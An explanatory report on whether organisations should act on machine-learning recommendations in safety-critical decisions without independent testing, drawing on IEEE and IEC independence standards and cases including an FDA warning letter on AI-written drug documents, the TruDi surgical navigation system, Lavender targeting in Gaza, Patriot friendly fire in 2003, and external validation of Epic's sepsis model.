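# When organisations should act on machine-learning recommendations without independent testing in safety-critical decisions

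## What does it mean to approve a recommendation without independent testing?

A machine-learning model is a computer program that learns its behaviour from example data instead of following rules that someone wrote. A recommendation is a model output that proposes or supports a particular action, such as an inspector passing a weld or a doctor withholding a treatment. The decision to take that action is safety-critical when an error in it can cause death, injury or serious environmental damage. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a US National Academies study, also includes damage to property.

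An organisation that receives a machine-learning recommendation can act on it immediately or first pay for an independent test of the model, designed and run by people who did not build it and gain nothing from its approval. The test costs money and takes time, and if the model is better than current practice, the delay also does harm. An organisation that skips the test usually has other evidence: the developer's figures, and perhaps some experience of its own or a way to examine the individual case. How much that evidence is worth depends on what exactly the organisation is approving.

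### Adopting a model and acting on its outputs

Organisations often talk as if approving a model for use and approving each of its recommendations were the same decision. For example, a safety manager adopts a weld classifier once for a whole department. Inspectors then act on its outputs one at a time, perhaps thousands of times, and somebody has to decide whether each weld needs another look.

Approving a model for use requires different evidence from approving one of its recommendations. Adoption depends on the failure probability per use, which is the chance that one use of the model gives a dangerously wrong output. If a test puts that chance at one in a thousand, the model should give about five dangerous outputs for a pipeline with 5,000 welds, but the test doesn't show which five. An output check is a measurement or examination that confirms or refutes a single recommendation before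 anyone acts on it. For example, an ultrasonic scan of one weld can almost settle whether the recommendation for that weld is right, but it leaves the model's failure probability about as uncertain as before.

| | Somebody checks the output | Nobody checks the output |
|---|---|---|
| **Outsiders have tested the model** | A blind-spot camera that a road-safety body has tested shows a clear lane, and the driver looks over her shoulder before she moves across. | The driver moves across on the camera's signal alone. |
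| **No outsider has tested the model** | A phone app labels a wild mushroom edible, and a mushroom expert examines it before anyone cooks it. | The picker cooks the mushroom because the app labelled it edible. |

The question concerns the bottom row, the models that no outsider has tested. The hard case is the picker who trusts the app. If an expert examines the mushroom first, that check may substitute for the missing test, provided the expert isn't swayed by automation bias, the tendency to agree with the machine. The top row falls outside the question, except when a tested model is used on cases that the test didn't cover, as in the weld example below.

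Output checks matter even for a model that has tested well. The textbook chapter *Safety* treats every learned model as an unreliable component, and argues that engineers can still build a safe system from such components if they add mechanisms that keep mistakes from turning into accidents. It uses an example from the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, in which thicker walls make a gas tank less likely to burst, but a burst may then happen at higher pressure and do more damage. A relief valve keeps even a thin-walled tank safe. Testing a model is like measuring the tank's walls, while an output check works more like the valve because it can keep the model's mistakes from causing accidents.

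### The evidence an organisation may hold

Some of the most useful advice on evidence short of a full test predates the current wave of machine learning. IEEE 1012, a standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), covers verification and validation, which means checking that software meets its specification and suits its purpose. An advisory annex to the 2004 edition (IEEE, 2005) considers software that a project takes from elsewhere, including off-the-shelf products, when the documents needed for a full check are missing. Buyers of machine-learning models are often in a similar position.

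The most readily available evidence is the developer's own test results, which come with the product. IEEE says these results give insight into the software's design and internal performance, but warns that they are limited to the testing the developer chose to do.

A buyer can go further and run the software on inputs with known answers, which IEEE calls black-box testing. Testing on the buyer's own cases is local validation, whoever runs it. Local validation is not always independent. If a vendor's engineer tries a weld classifier on a factory's archive of images, the test is local but not independent. A university that tries the classifier on its own archive performs an independent test, though not one that is local to any factory. Either test may be useful, but black-box testing can miss a latent fault as long as the fault doesn't affect the outputs.

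Independent tests are not necessarily relevant, either. In *Verification of the learned model*, Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson say that test cases should cover the intended operating conditions and correspond to something that matters in use. For a car's vision model, they prefer tests that vary the weather to tests that vary the image contrast.

Another source of evidence is the record of past use, which is valuable because it comes from real operation. IEEE recommends looking at how the software performed in systems similar to the new one. But a similar system can still differ in ways that bring out errors the old one never triggered. Many interactions also go unrecorded, and users' accounts are partial.

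An annex to the IEEE standard ranks the options for assessing reused software by desirability. The last is circumstantial evidence, such as operating history, test history, audits, interviews and engineering judgment. A project that cannot verify reused software at the appropriate level may rely on this evidence if it recognises the risk and accounts for it in its plans for reducing risk. The annex therefore allows approval without a full check as a last resort, with the project expected to document and track the risk.

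### Who counts as independent

IEEE separates technical, managerial and financial independence.

Technical independence means that the testers took no part in development, form their own understanding of the problem, and use their own test tools or examine shared ones for faults that could mask errors. Managerial independence means that a separate organisation chooses what to test, by which methods and when, and reports its findings without asking the developer for approval. Financial independence means that someone outside the development organisation holds the testing budget, so that nobody can reduce the testing by diverting its funds. IEEE (2025) has published a newer edition, IEEE 1012-2024, since the 2004 text, but the distinction is still used in practice. NASA's *IV&V Services Overview* explains independence by the same three parts.

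An organisation can have one kind of independence without another. The National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, a chapter from a 1993 review of Space Shuttle software, describes a safety office at NASA's Johnson Space Center that was outside the Shuttle programme's management because it reported to the centre's director. But the programme funded part of the office's software checking, so the office lacked financial independence. The US Navy achieved all three kinds of independence for its Trident submarines by having one naval laboratory write the software and a separate one check it.

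Testers inside the developer's own company tend to share the assumptions that hid an error from their colleagues. They also face pressure from those colleagues, and the development group can cut their budget. However, they know the system and cost less than outside testers. The US Air Force told the National Academies' reviewers that the further removed checkers were from daily development, the later their findings arrived. IEEE nonetheless says that regulations and standards generally require full technical, managerial and financial independence for software whose failure could cause loss of life. By this measure, a laboratory that a model's vendor hires, briefs and pays may have only technical independence.

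IEC 61508, the international standard for the functional safety of electronic and programmable systems, sets levels of independence for whoever carries out a functional safety assessment, a formal judgment on whether a project has done its safety work properly. The final draft of the first edition (IEC, 1997) based the minimum level on the possible consequences of a failure.

| Typical consequence of a failure | Minimum independence of the assessor |
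|---|---|
| Minor injury | Independent person |
| Serious permanent injury, or one death | Independent person or department, depending on circumstances |
| Several deaths | Independent department or organisation, depending on circumstances |
| Very many deaths | Independent organisation |

The draft repeats the same steps for safety integrity levels, the standard's grades from 1 to 4 for how dependable a safety function must be. The 2010 edition kept this scale, as shown by the table reproduced in *Functional Safety Assessments*, a page from the supplier Yokogawa. Yokogawa adds that the end user may delegate the safety work but keeps final responsibility for it.

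An assessment of this kind is broader than an independent test. According to Intertek's *A Closer Look at Clause 8 of IEC 61508-1* (2026), the assessor confirms that the developer followed the safety lifecycle correctly and that the results suit the claimed integrity level. But the assessment is weaker in one respect, because the assessor could do much of this by reviewing tests that the developer ran. A buyer who hears of an "independent assessment" should therefore ask whether the assessors ran the model themselves.

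### A weld image labelled "sound"

Suppose a classifier labels an X-ray image of a weld "sound". If the weld is cracked, the label is a false clearance, meaning an output that indicates no hazard when there is one. Labelling a good weld "cracked" is a false alarm. A false alarm leads to a second examination and perhaps a needless repair. After a false clearance, the cracked weld goes into service, and nobody looks for the crack because the file shows a pass. The difference in harm is not always so large, since in medicine a false alarm can send a healthy patient to surgery.

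A single accuracy figure combines false clearances with false alarms. If 30 of 1,000 welds have cracks, a classifier that labels every weld "sound" is 97 percent accurate but clears all 30 cracked welds. An organisation deciding whether to rely on a classifier therefore needs to know its rate of false clearances separately.

An organisation also needs to know where a model's error rate applies. Suppose the testers used images of carbon-steel welds in thin plate, all from one type of X-ray machine. These are the model's tested conditions, the inputs and circumstances for which somebody has measured its accuracy. A contractor then submits an image of a thick stainless-steel weld from another machine. The model labels the weld "sound", but nobody knows how often that label is wrong for such welds. Using a model outside its tested conditions in this way is called extrapolation. Some developers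 publish an applicability domain, the set of inputs for which they consider the predictions reliable. If that domain is wider than the tested conditions, only the developer's opinion supports the model's reliability on the untested inputs.

Learned models are especially vulnerable to changes in the cases they see, because training reduces total errors partly by accepting worse performance on rare cases. The error rate rises when those cases become common. The National Academies' committee gives the example of a medical imaging system trained on a university hospital's patients and then used at a hospital that treats veterans or rural people. Models also learn accidental cues. One system for telling bears from dogs relied on snow in the background, and it would have scored perfectly on a test set in which the bears also appeared in snow.

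### From 97 percent to one in a billion

Ordinary machine-learning performance falls far short of what safety engineers expect, according to the National Academies' committee. The committee cites 97.0 percent accuracy for the best vision model on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and an error rate of 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion, as a common baseline for a safety-critical system. The model's 3 percent error rate is 30 million times that baseline. *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025) reports that the committee's chair, George Pappas, drew the contrast more loosely at a webinar, saying that people in machine learning may be happy with 95 or 97 percent.

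The comparison is rough because a wrong label on a photograph is mostly harmless, and the one-in-a-billion figure describes a whole system with all its safeguards. The committee's summary also does not specify whether that figure applies per hour or per decision. The ImageNet figure comes from a 2019 paper, so newer models may well do better, but even 99.9 percent accuracy would mean an error rate a million times higher than one in a billion. Not every safety-critical decision needs the strictest target. The National Academies' committee suggests the lowest integrity level for traffic lights at an intersection and the highest for fly-by-wire flight controls.

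The National Academies judge that existing machine-learning methods cannot close the gap alone, so engineers have to add safeguards around the model. They can add radar that still works when the camera fails, or have the model output an uncertainty estimate for each case so that the system can respond. Thomas Dietterich, a member of the committee, attributes part of the problem to how researchers measure performance. In the webinar that Frueh covered, he said that machine-learning researchers have generally looked at average accuracy, while safety engineers worry about the worst case.

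Testing matters more for machine-learning models than for conventional software, because mathematical proof of correct behaviour does not scale to large neural networks, and people struggle even to specify what "there is a car in this image" means. The National Academies' committee concludes that verification has to rely on testing. An organisation that forgoes independent testing of a learned model therefore gives up one of the few strong forms of evidence available.

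### Four answers in dispute

Specialists disagree about when an organisation may do so.

- **Always test independently.** Ashmore and colleagues come close to this position, since they make an independent examination of performance and robustness part of verifying a learned model in any field, though they do not insist on an outside organisation.
- **Scale the testing to the risk.** Intertek, which sells safety assessments and so has a commercial interest in the matter, draws this principle from IEC 61508: the greater the possible harm, the more independent the scrutiny.
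- **Test only when the test is worth its cost.** Decision analysts would pay for a test only if its price is below the value of information, meaning the expected saving from deciding after the test instead of before it.
- **Start using the system and monitor it.** Developers of autonomous vehicles, as *Safety* describes their practice, gather part of their evidence through staged use, in which exposure grows step by step as the record allows, from simulation to closed tracks to public roads with a human driver ready to take over.

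## What happened when recommendations were accepted without adequate checks?

The recorded cases come from a drug factory, sinus surgery, the war in Gaza and the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The strength of the evidence varies widely. The drug company told government inspectors how it had used AI, whereas the Israeli army denies having the kind of system its own officers described to a journalist. Investigators have studied the Iraq shootings most closely, although the weapon involved predates the current use of machine learning.

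### Purolea Cosmetics Lab

Purolea Cosmetics Lab of Livonia, Michigan, made homeopathic drugs, including some labelled as relief for shingles and genital herpes. When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspected its factory in October 2025, the company told inspectors that it had used AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) to help it follow FDA rules. According to the FDA's *Warning Letter 320-26-58* (2026), the company used AI to create its drug specifications, procedures and master production or control records (the instructions for making each batch).

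The FDA's published letter mentions no test of the agents, and the FDA blacked out what may be their name. Purolea could have caught their mistakes without testing the agents if its quality unit, the staff who decide whether a batch can go on sale, had reviewed the documents as it should have. The company also skipped process validation, which means gathering evidence that a manufacturing process reliably makes a product that meets its specification. When the inspectors pointed this out, the company said it hadn't known about the requirement because the AI agent had never told it.

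An omission like this is hard to catch by reading a model's output. A reviewer can correct a wrong temperature in a procedure, but the text gives no sign that a step is missing. Purolea assumed that no further step was necessary because the agent hadn't mentioned one, and only someone who already knew the drug regulations would have noticed the gap.

The FDA classed the drugs as adulterated, a legal term that covers drugs made in insanitary conditions or outside good manufacturing practice. Purolea stopped production, but some of its products were still in distribution and within their expiry dates. The FDA reported no injuries. If Purolea resumes production using AI, the agency expects an authorised person from the quality unit to review and clear any output from an AI agent, but it did not ask for the agent itself to be tested.

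AI was only part of the trouble at Purolea. Inspectors found insects, filth and leaves in the factory, and a loading-bay door that opened directly onto the manufacturing area. The company released drugs without testing them for microbes and did not adequately test its ingredients. It also relied on suppliers' certificates of analysis without establishing that their tests were reliable, much as a buyer might rely on a developer's accuracy figures. A company this lax could easily have missed process validation with a human consultant too. The FDA's findings on the missing checks are solid because they rest on an inspection and the company's own statements, but the agency did not trace any specific drug defect to an error in an AI-written document.

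### The TruDi navigation system

A surgical navigation system shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. In 2021 Acclarent, then a unit of Johnson & Johnson, announced that it had added machine learning to its TruDi Navigation System, which had been on the market for about three years. The software identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon chooses.

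*As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), a Reuters investigation of the device that appeared in Tuoi Tre News, describes no independent test of the new software. A lawsuit alleges that Acclarent aimed for only 80 percent accuracy in some of the new technology before adding it to TruDi. Even if that is true, we can't tell much about the danger from this figure unless we know what counted as an error, since a path that is slightly too long and a path through an artery could both be "inaccurate".

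A trial on patients is the check most likely to have been missing. FDA rules do not require one for most AI-enabled devices. Alexander Everhart, a specialist in device regulation at Washington University in St. Louis, told Reuters that makers instead cite devices the FDA has already authorised, which had no AI. Reuters does not report what evidence the FDA had on TruDi's software.

Before the change, the FDA had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. It has since received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events. According to these reports, at least 10 people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025, and in most of the cases the system allegedly gave surgeons the wrong location for their instruments. In one case a surgeon punctured the base of a patient's skull. Two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery, and both have sued in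 Texas.

The same surgeon operated on both stroke patients. He had consulted for Acclarent since 2014 and received more than $550,000 in fees through 2024, including at least $135,000 related to TruDi. One of the lawsuits says he warned the company of unresolved problems before it released the software, but Reuters could not establish whether he did. Any favourable opinion from him would not have been financially independent under IEEE's definition.

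Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong, and that no credible evidence connects the system or its AI to any injury. Acclarent denies the allegations in both lawsuits and says it distributed TruDi but did not design or make it. Causation remains unproven, and the FDA warns that such reports often lack detail, sometimes describe one incident several times, and cannot establish blame on their own.

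Reports about TruDi rose from eight in about three years to 100 in about four, so the yearly rate rose about ninefold. This is weak evidence that the device became more dangerous, because Reuters does not give the number of operations in which surgeons used it. If surgeons also used it nine times as often, the risk per operation may not have changed. News of the AI feature may also have made hospitals more likely to report problems.

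### Lavender

In Yuval Abraham's *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation for the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call, six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers describe Lavender, a system that picks out people as potential bombing targets. They say it learns the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad from surveillance data, then scores almost every resident of Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to be a militant. At its peak, the officers say, it marked about 37,000 people.

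According to the officers, the army's intelligence staff tested Lavender about two weeks into the war by manually checking a random sample of several hundred people it had marked. They found that the system was right about these people's affiliation with Hamas 90 percent of the time. The test was a local validation but was not independent. The army then gave officers general approval to adopt Lavender's lists.

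A 10 percent error rate across 37,000 people would mean 3,700 were wrongly marked, and the true number could be higher. One officer said that the army lowered the score required for an attack on days when targets ran short, and that a broader definition of a Hamas operative brought in police and civil defence workers. The sample could not show how accurate the system was at a lower threshold, so applying the 90 percent figure there was extrapolation. Another source said the training data had included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. If the staff who checked the sample used an equally loose definition, they would have counted some civilians as correct results.

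Officers no longer had to examine the intelligence behind each person Lavender marked. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and checked only that it was a man, because the armed groups have no women in their ranks. This check could catch only women marked by mistake. The same officer said most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a militant gave his phone to another man, such as a son or older brother, so the check missed the most common error the officers knew about.

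The dangerous error in a target list is a false alarm, rather than a false clearance as with a weld. The officers say such an error could kill a whole household, because the army preferred to bomb marked men at home, usually at night with their families there. They say it permitted the deaths of up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. In their account, thousands of people who had taken no part in the fighting died because of the program's decisions.

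Some of the officers defended the practice. One argued that a junior militant was not worth an analyst's time, so the army had to accept a margin of error. Another trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. The first argument resembles the decision analysts' position that a check should be worth the time and effort it takes. But the army saved the analysts' time while the people in the houses bore the risk, and a calculation that leaves out that risk will favour too few checks.

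The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected the account in a statement to the Guardian. The IDF says it does not use AI to identify terrorist operatives or to predict whether someone is one. It calls the system a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and says its directives require analysts to examine every target independently. The IDF's own page does not name Lavender, but the Guardian's copy does in its heading, *Israel Defence Forces' response to claims about use of 'Lavender' AI database* (2024).

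Part of this denial is compatible with the officers' testimony, because officers can skip an examination that the army requires. But the army's description of the system contradicts their testimony. Abraham cites a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University in which the head of an army data science centre described a tool that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants. The lecturer said that his team ranked the results and set a threshold, but that people make the final decision. The lecture makes it harder to believe that the army had no predictive tool of this kind, but it does not confirm how officers used one in Gaza.

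Press coverage provides less independent confirmation than the number of reports suggests. Ynetnews repeats the 90 percent figure from the Guardian, whose report draws on the same sources as +972's because +972 shared their accounts with the Guardian (Fortune, 2024). Other organisations have criticised the army's tools more generally. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools used in Gaza rely on faulty data and inexact approximations, and RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a British defence institute, finds that the army's use of AI has been more about speed than accuracy. The claims about the sample, the 20-second check and the number of deaths due to Lavender remain allegations.

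### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The US Army's Patriot system detects and shoots down missiles and aircraft. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, its software classified a British Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. In a separate incident, it classified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. Patriot units fired on both aircraft, killing three crew members.

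Unlike Purolea's AI agents, Patriot had gone through years of testing, and the tests had found the fault. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a US Army researcher's review of how the system's designers had treated its human operators, reports that Patriot had misclassified targets in several operational tests. The developers did not fully correct the problem, and the information was not added to training or operating procedures. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that the electronic system meant to identify friendly aircraft performed very poorly in Iraq, as it already had in many training exercises.

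The Army had assumed that crews would make up for the software's errors, but Hawley says nobody tested this assumption. The crew that shot down the Tornado had less than 10 seconds to decide, and the culture around Patriot encouraged crews to react fast and trust the system without question. Crews were also out of practice with aircraft. Patriot officers had trained mainly for ballistic missiles over the previous 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of everything in the air had atrophied, according to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

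The shootings, deaths and misclassifications are beyond dispute. Several official investigations examined them, and the Defense Science Board and Hawley's team independently recommended giving operators more control. The exact causes are less certain. The Defense Science Board describes a complex chain of failures and says investigators often lacked the data to identify them.

After the friendly-fire deaths in Iraq, the Army ran an operational test of revised software and a new command centre, but similar errors were still all too frequent. Hawley reports that those who requested the software's release mostly ignored the human-performance problems found in the test.

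Yet the same automation also worked as the Army intended. Patriot engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. The Defense Science Board counts eight engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and none of the missiles caused damage or loss of life. Crews have only seconds to respond to a ballistic missile, so a slow human check could have led to deaths. The Board accepts that a largely automatic design would be necessary under heavy missile attack.

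Patriot had a long history of tests, so this record does not support relying on lightly tested models. It also shows why a good record on one task can mislead. The nine missiles came during 30 days in which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,000 for every missile. With so many friendly flights, even a tiny misclassification rate could lead a crew that had learned to trust the software to treat a friendly plane as a threat.

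### A survey of AI-written safety documents

These incidents don't show how often workplaces accept AI outputs without a check. In September 2026, TRADESAFE, a US company that sells workplace safety equipment, surveyed 514 US workers in manufacturing, construction, warehousing, logistics and the skilled trades about AI-written safety documents. Of the 399 who could see how their employer produces safety documents, 51 percent said the employer uses generative AI to help write them (Tilo, 2026, *Does anyone answer for AI errors in safety procedures?*).

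A typical document might be a lockout procedure, which tells workers how to cut a machine's power and keep it off during repairs. If a step is missing, the machine can start with someone's hands inside it. The survey covered whether anyone independently reviews the documents before use, but not whether anyone tests the AI tools.

| Role | Share who said that someone independently reviews AI-written safety documents |
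|---|---|
| Company leaders | 74% |
| Supervisors and managers | 52% |
| Frontline workers | 36% |
| Safety professionals | 23% |
| All respondents | 49% |

The disagreement between the roles is more informative than the average. Safety professionals reported independent review least often, though they would be expected to do it or at least know about it. Herbert Post, a TRADESAFE vice president, told EHS Today's *Is AI Causing Safety Errors?* (2026) that leaders may presume someone checked a document while the people closest to the work know that nobody did. That is plausible, but the groups may also work for different employers or define independent review differently.

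Thirty-six percent of workers said they had seen an AI-written safety document with a fault such as an outdated requirement or a missing step. A fifth reported an adverse outcome linked to such an error. Near misses were the most common, at 11 percent, while 3 percent reported serious injuries. If the 3 percent refers to the whole sample, it represents about 15 people, some of whom could have seen the same accident. Nobody appears to have checked whether AI wrote the faulty passage or whether the fault caused the injury.

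TRADESAFE sells lockout devices, so it benefits when employers worry about lockout errors. Neither Tilo nor EHS Today explains how the company recruited its respondents, so the percentages may not hold for US workplaces in general. The survey is reasonable evidence that unreviewed AI safety documents are in use, but weak evidence of how many people they have hurt.

### The missing checks compared

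Independent testing of the model would not have solved the problem in most of these cases.

| Case | Testing before use | Most important missing check | Reported harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purolea | None on record | Review by someone who knew the drug rules, and process validation | No injuries reported |
| TruDi | Not public | Possibly a trial on patients | At least 10 injuries, cause in dispute |
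| Lavender, by the officers' account | Army staff checked several hundred marked people | Examination of the intelligence on each person | Deaths of civilians, which the officers attribute to the program and the army's policy |
| Patriot | Years of tests that had exposed the fault | A test of whether crews could catch the software's errors | Three deaths |
| AI-written safety documents | Not covered by the survey | Review by a qualified person | Injuries that workers attribute to AI errors |

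TruDi provides the best argument for an independent test, but it is also the case with the least certain cause. If the claims in the lawsuits are true, outside testers could have found the navigation errors before surgeons relied on the system. At Purolea, a competent reviewer could have done more good than a test of the agent, because even an agent with excellent average results can leave out a legal requirement. With Lavender, an outside team might have questioned the definition of a militant, but the officers say the army already knew of a 10 percent error rate and accepted it.

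The Army needed to test how many wrong classifications Patriot crews could catch under time pressure, because another trial of the software alone would only have found the same misclassifications again. It also needed someone with the authority to delay the system if crews caught too few, since test results do not protect anyone when the organisation neither fixes the fault nor tells the users.

### Why known failures give no failure rate

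Estimating a failure probability per use from these cases requires the number of uses as well as the number of failures. Only the Patriot record comes close to providing both, and the result depends on what counts as a use. Two of the 11 engagements by US Patriot units hit friendly aircraft, which is 18 percent. Measured against 41,000 coalition sorties, the rate is about one in 20,000. The Defense Science Board points out that Patriot units had millions of possible chances to observe a friendly aircraft. If the count were two million, the rate would be one in a million.

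All of these figures are correct. A pilot about to take off cares about the risk per sortie. A crew whose software has just classified an object as an incoming missile needs to know how often such classifications are false, and the 18 percent figure is much closer to that. Because a developer could truthfully quote one in a million for the same system, an organisation that receives a failure rate should ask whether it is per sortie, per classification or per something else.

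The other cases lack even this information. Reuters has no count of TruDi operations, and nobody knows how many companies have used AI to write manufacturing procedures without trouble. The known cases are also an unrepresentative sample. Inspectors found the Purolea case during a visit, and the Lavender claims became public because officers talked to a journalist. Successful uses rarely get such attention, which makes AI look more dangerous than it is. But many failures also go unnoticed, such as a cracked weld that passed inspection and hasn't broken yet, and these make AI look safer. Because nobody knows which effect is larger, the published cases could either overstate or understate the risk. A test avoids this problem by fixing the set of cases in advance and counting both correct and wrong outputs.

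## How well do developers' own test results hold up when others test the model?

The best-documented comparison between a developer's test results and outsiders' results is for a model for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which early treatment saves lives.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems makes the electronic record software that many US hospitals use. In 2018 it released the Epic Sepsis Model, which scores each patient's risk of sepsis several times an hour and can alert staff when the score passes a threshold. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83 in its documentation.

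The area under the curve (AUC) measures how well a model ranks patients. If we pick one patient with sepsis and one without, the AUC is the chance that the model gives the higher score to the patient with sepsis. A coin toss would get 0.5 and a perfect model would get 1.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) compared the Epic Sepsis Model's scores with outcomes for 27,697 patients over 38,455 hospital stays, 7 percent of which involved sepsis. The team was from the University of Michigan's medical school and used past data, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The AUC was only 0.63, which means that if the model scored pairs of patients, one with sepsis and one without, it would rank the wrong patient higher in about 37 of every 100 pairs.

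Michigan's hospital used an alert threshold within the range that Epic suggested. At that threshold, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the model missed 67 percent of patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts on 18 percent of all patients. Only 12 percent of those alerts were correct. In 1,000 hospital stays with 70 cases of sepsis, that means about 180 alerts, just over 20 of them correct, and 47 missed cases. If staff take the absence of an alert as reassurance, a missed case becomes a false clearance.

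Epic disputed the findings. Healthcare Innovation reported the company's claim that the Michigan team had set a low threshold, which would produce more false alarms. A study of 11,500 patients also associated the system with a 4 percent reduction in deaths among sepsis patients. The low threshold can't explain the missed cases, because a higher one would have missed more, and the AUC doesn't depend on any single threshold. The study of deaths is a better defence, because a model that ranks patients poorly might still save lives by prompting a nurse to check on them. But a hospital that installs a sepsis alert may also improve its sepsis care in other ways.

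Part of the gap came from different definitions of sepsis. Epic used billing codes. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that a definition based on billing codes is imprecise and not the one that matters to patients.

Another problem was that the model's inputs included antibiotics, which doctors often order because they already suspect sepsis. When Michigan researchers later tested the model using only data from before patients with sepsis had received treatment or tests, it did no better than chance, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*.

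Epic released a rebuilt version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can retrain on their own past patients. Its staff told outside researchers in a 2025 video meeting that the new model's AUC was 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. Wong, Currey and colleagues then tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). This time, Epic's figures held up reasonably well.

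| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score at which the model catches 60% of the cases in the analysis | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Share of sepsis patients left out for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The new version beat the original at every site, but its performance still varied widely between sites. At Michigan, it missed 40 percent of cases with a threshold of 14, and would have missed more with Emory's threshold of 37. The model can't reliably score patients in their first hour if they haven't had a blood count, so the researchers excluded those who developed sepsis in that hour without one. Counting these patients as missed lowers the share of sepsis patients the model caught at Michigan from 60 percent to about 42 percent.

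By August 2025, health organisations with 731 hospitals between them were using the new version. More than 100 organisations still used the original, four years after the Michigan test.

### Results for other models

*External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) reviewed 86 algorithms that read medical images. Researchers had tested each one on data from its original source (internal validation) and on data from elsewhere (external validation). Seventy of the 86 did worse on the outside data. Forty-two lost at least 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 21 lost at least 0.10. Epic's original model lost 0.13 to 0.20 at Michigan, which would put it in the worst quarter of this group. A March 2025 review in the journal *Healthcare*, cited by Healthcare Brew (2025), found that even AI programs with strong clinical data before launch frequently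 perform worse in varied real-world settings.

Internal results can also be too high because of data leakage, in which information from the test cases reaches the model during training. Suppose a hospital X-rays the same patient twice, and the developer puts one image in the training set and the other in the test set. The model can then score well by recognising the patient instead of the disease. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, found reports of leakage in 17 scientific fields, affecting 294 papers. When they corrected the leakage in studies that predict civil wars, complex machine-learning models did no better than much older statistical methods.

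Testing on another hospital's patients would expose the model that recognises individual patients, but it might not expose one that relies on antibiotic orders, because doctors everywhere order antibiotics when they suspect sepsis. Kapoor and Narayanan also count such inputs as leakage. To find this problem, testers have to discard the predictions the model made after doctors had acted.

### Recalls of AI-enabled medical devices

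Recalls after products go on sale provide a different kind of evidence. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) checked 950 FDA-cleared AI-enabled devices against the agency's recall database and linked 60 of them to 182 recalls. About 43 percent of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all devices cleared through the same regulatory route.

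Clinical validation means testing a device on data from patients, either past records or a new trial. Lee and colleagues found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation, after adjusting for company type, clearance year and medical specialty. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 1.6 to 4.7, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. Devices with no reported validation also averaged 3.4 recalls each, compared with 1.9 for devices tested on past records and 2.0 for those tested in a new trial.

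The US health department told Healthcare Brew that it could not confirm the study's numbers. However, Ren and Caiani (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found a similar association among 903 devices. Both teams studied FDA-authorised devices, so their samples probably overlap, and the second result adds less evidence than one from a separate sample would.

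None of this proves that validation prevents recalls. A company that skips clinical validation may also be careless about design and manufacturing, in which case a trial alone would not have prevented the recall. Publicly traded companies made 53 percent of the devices but accounted for 92 percent of the recalls, perhaps because they sell more units and so hear about more faults. Lee and colleagues adjusted for whether a company was public but not for how many units it had sold. They also took validation status from FDA summaries, so a company that ran a trial but didn't report it was counted as having run none. Twenty-seven of the recalls concerned physical or biochemical hazards, which a test of a model's accuracy might not reveal.

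Even if clinical validation prevents recalls, it need not be independent, because a manufacturer can run a trial of its own device. Lee and colleagues did not separate such trials from those that outsiders ran, so their study supports testing on patients more than it supports testing by outsiders. The same is true of the case of the TruDi navigation system, because a trial by its manufacturer might also have exposed any fault.

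### Which hospitals test on their own patients

*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 71 percent of US hospitals used predictive AI in their electronic records in 2024, the latest year with available survey results. Of these hospitals, 82 percent had evaluated at least some of their models for accuracy. The share that had evaluated all or most of them rose from 63 percent in 2023 to 71 percent in 2024.

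Another 15 percent of the hospitals did not know whether anyone had evaluated their models, so only about 3 percent said that nobody had. The "don't know" group is more worrying because the survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's information technology. If that person can't say whether anyone has checked a model, the doctors who use it probably can't either.

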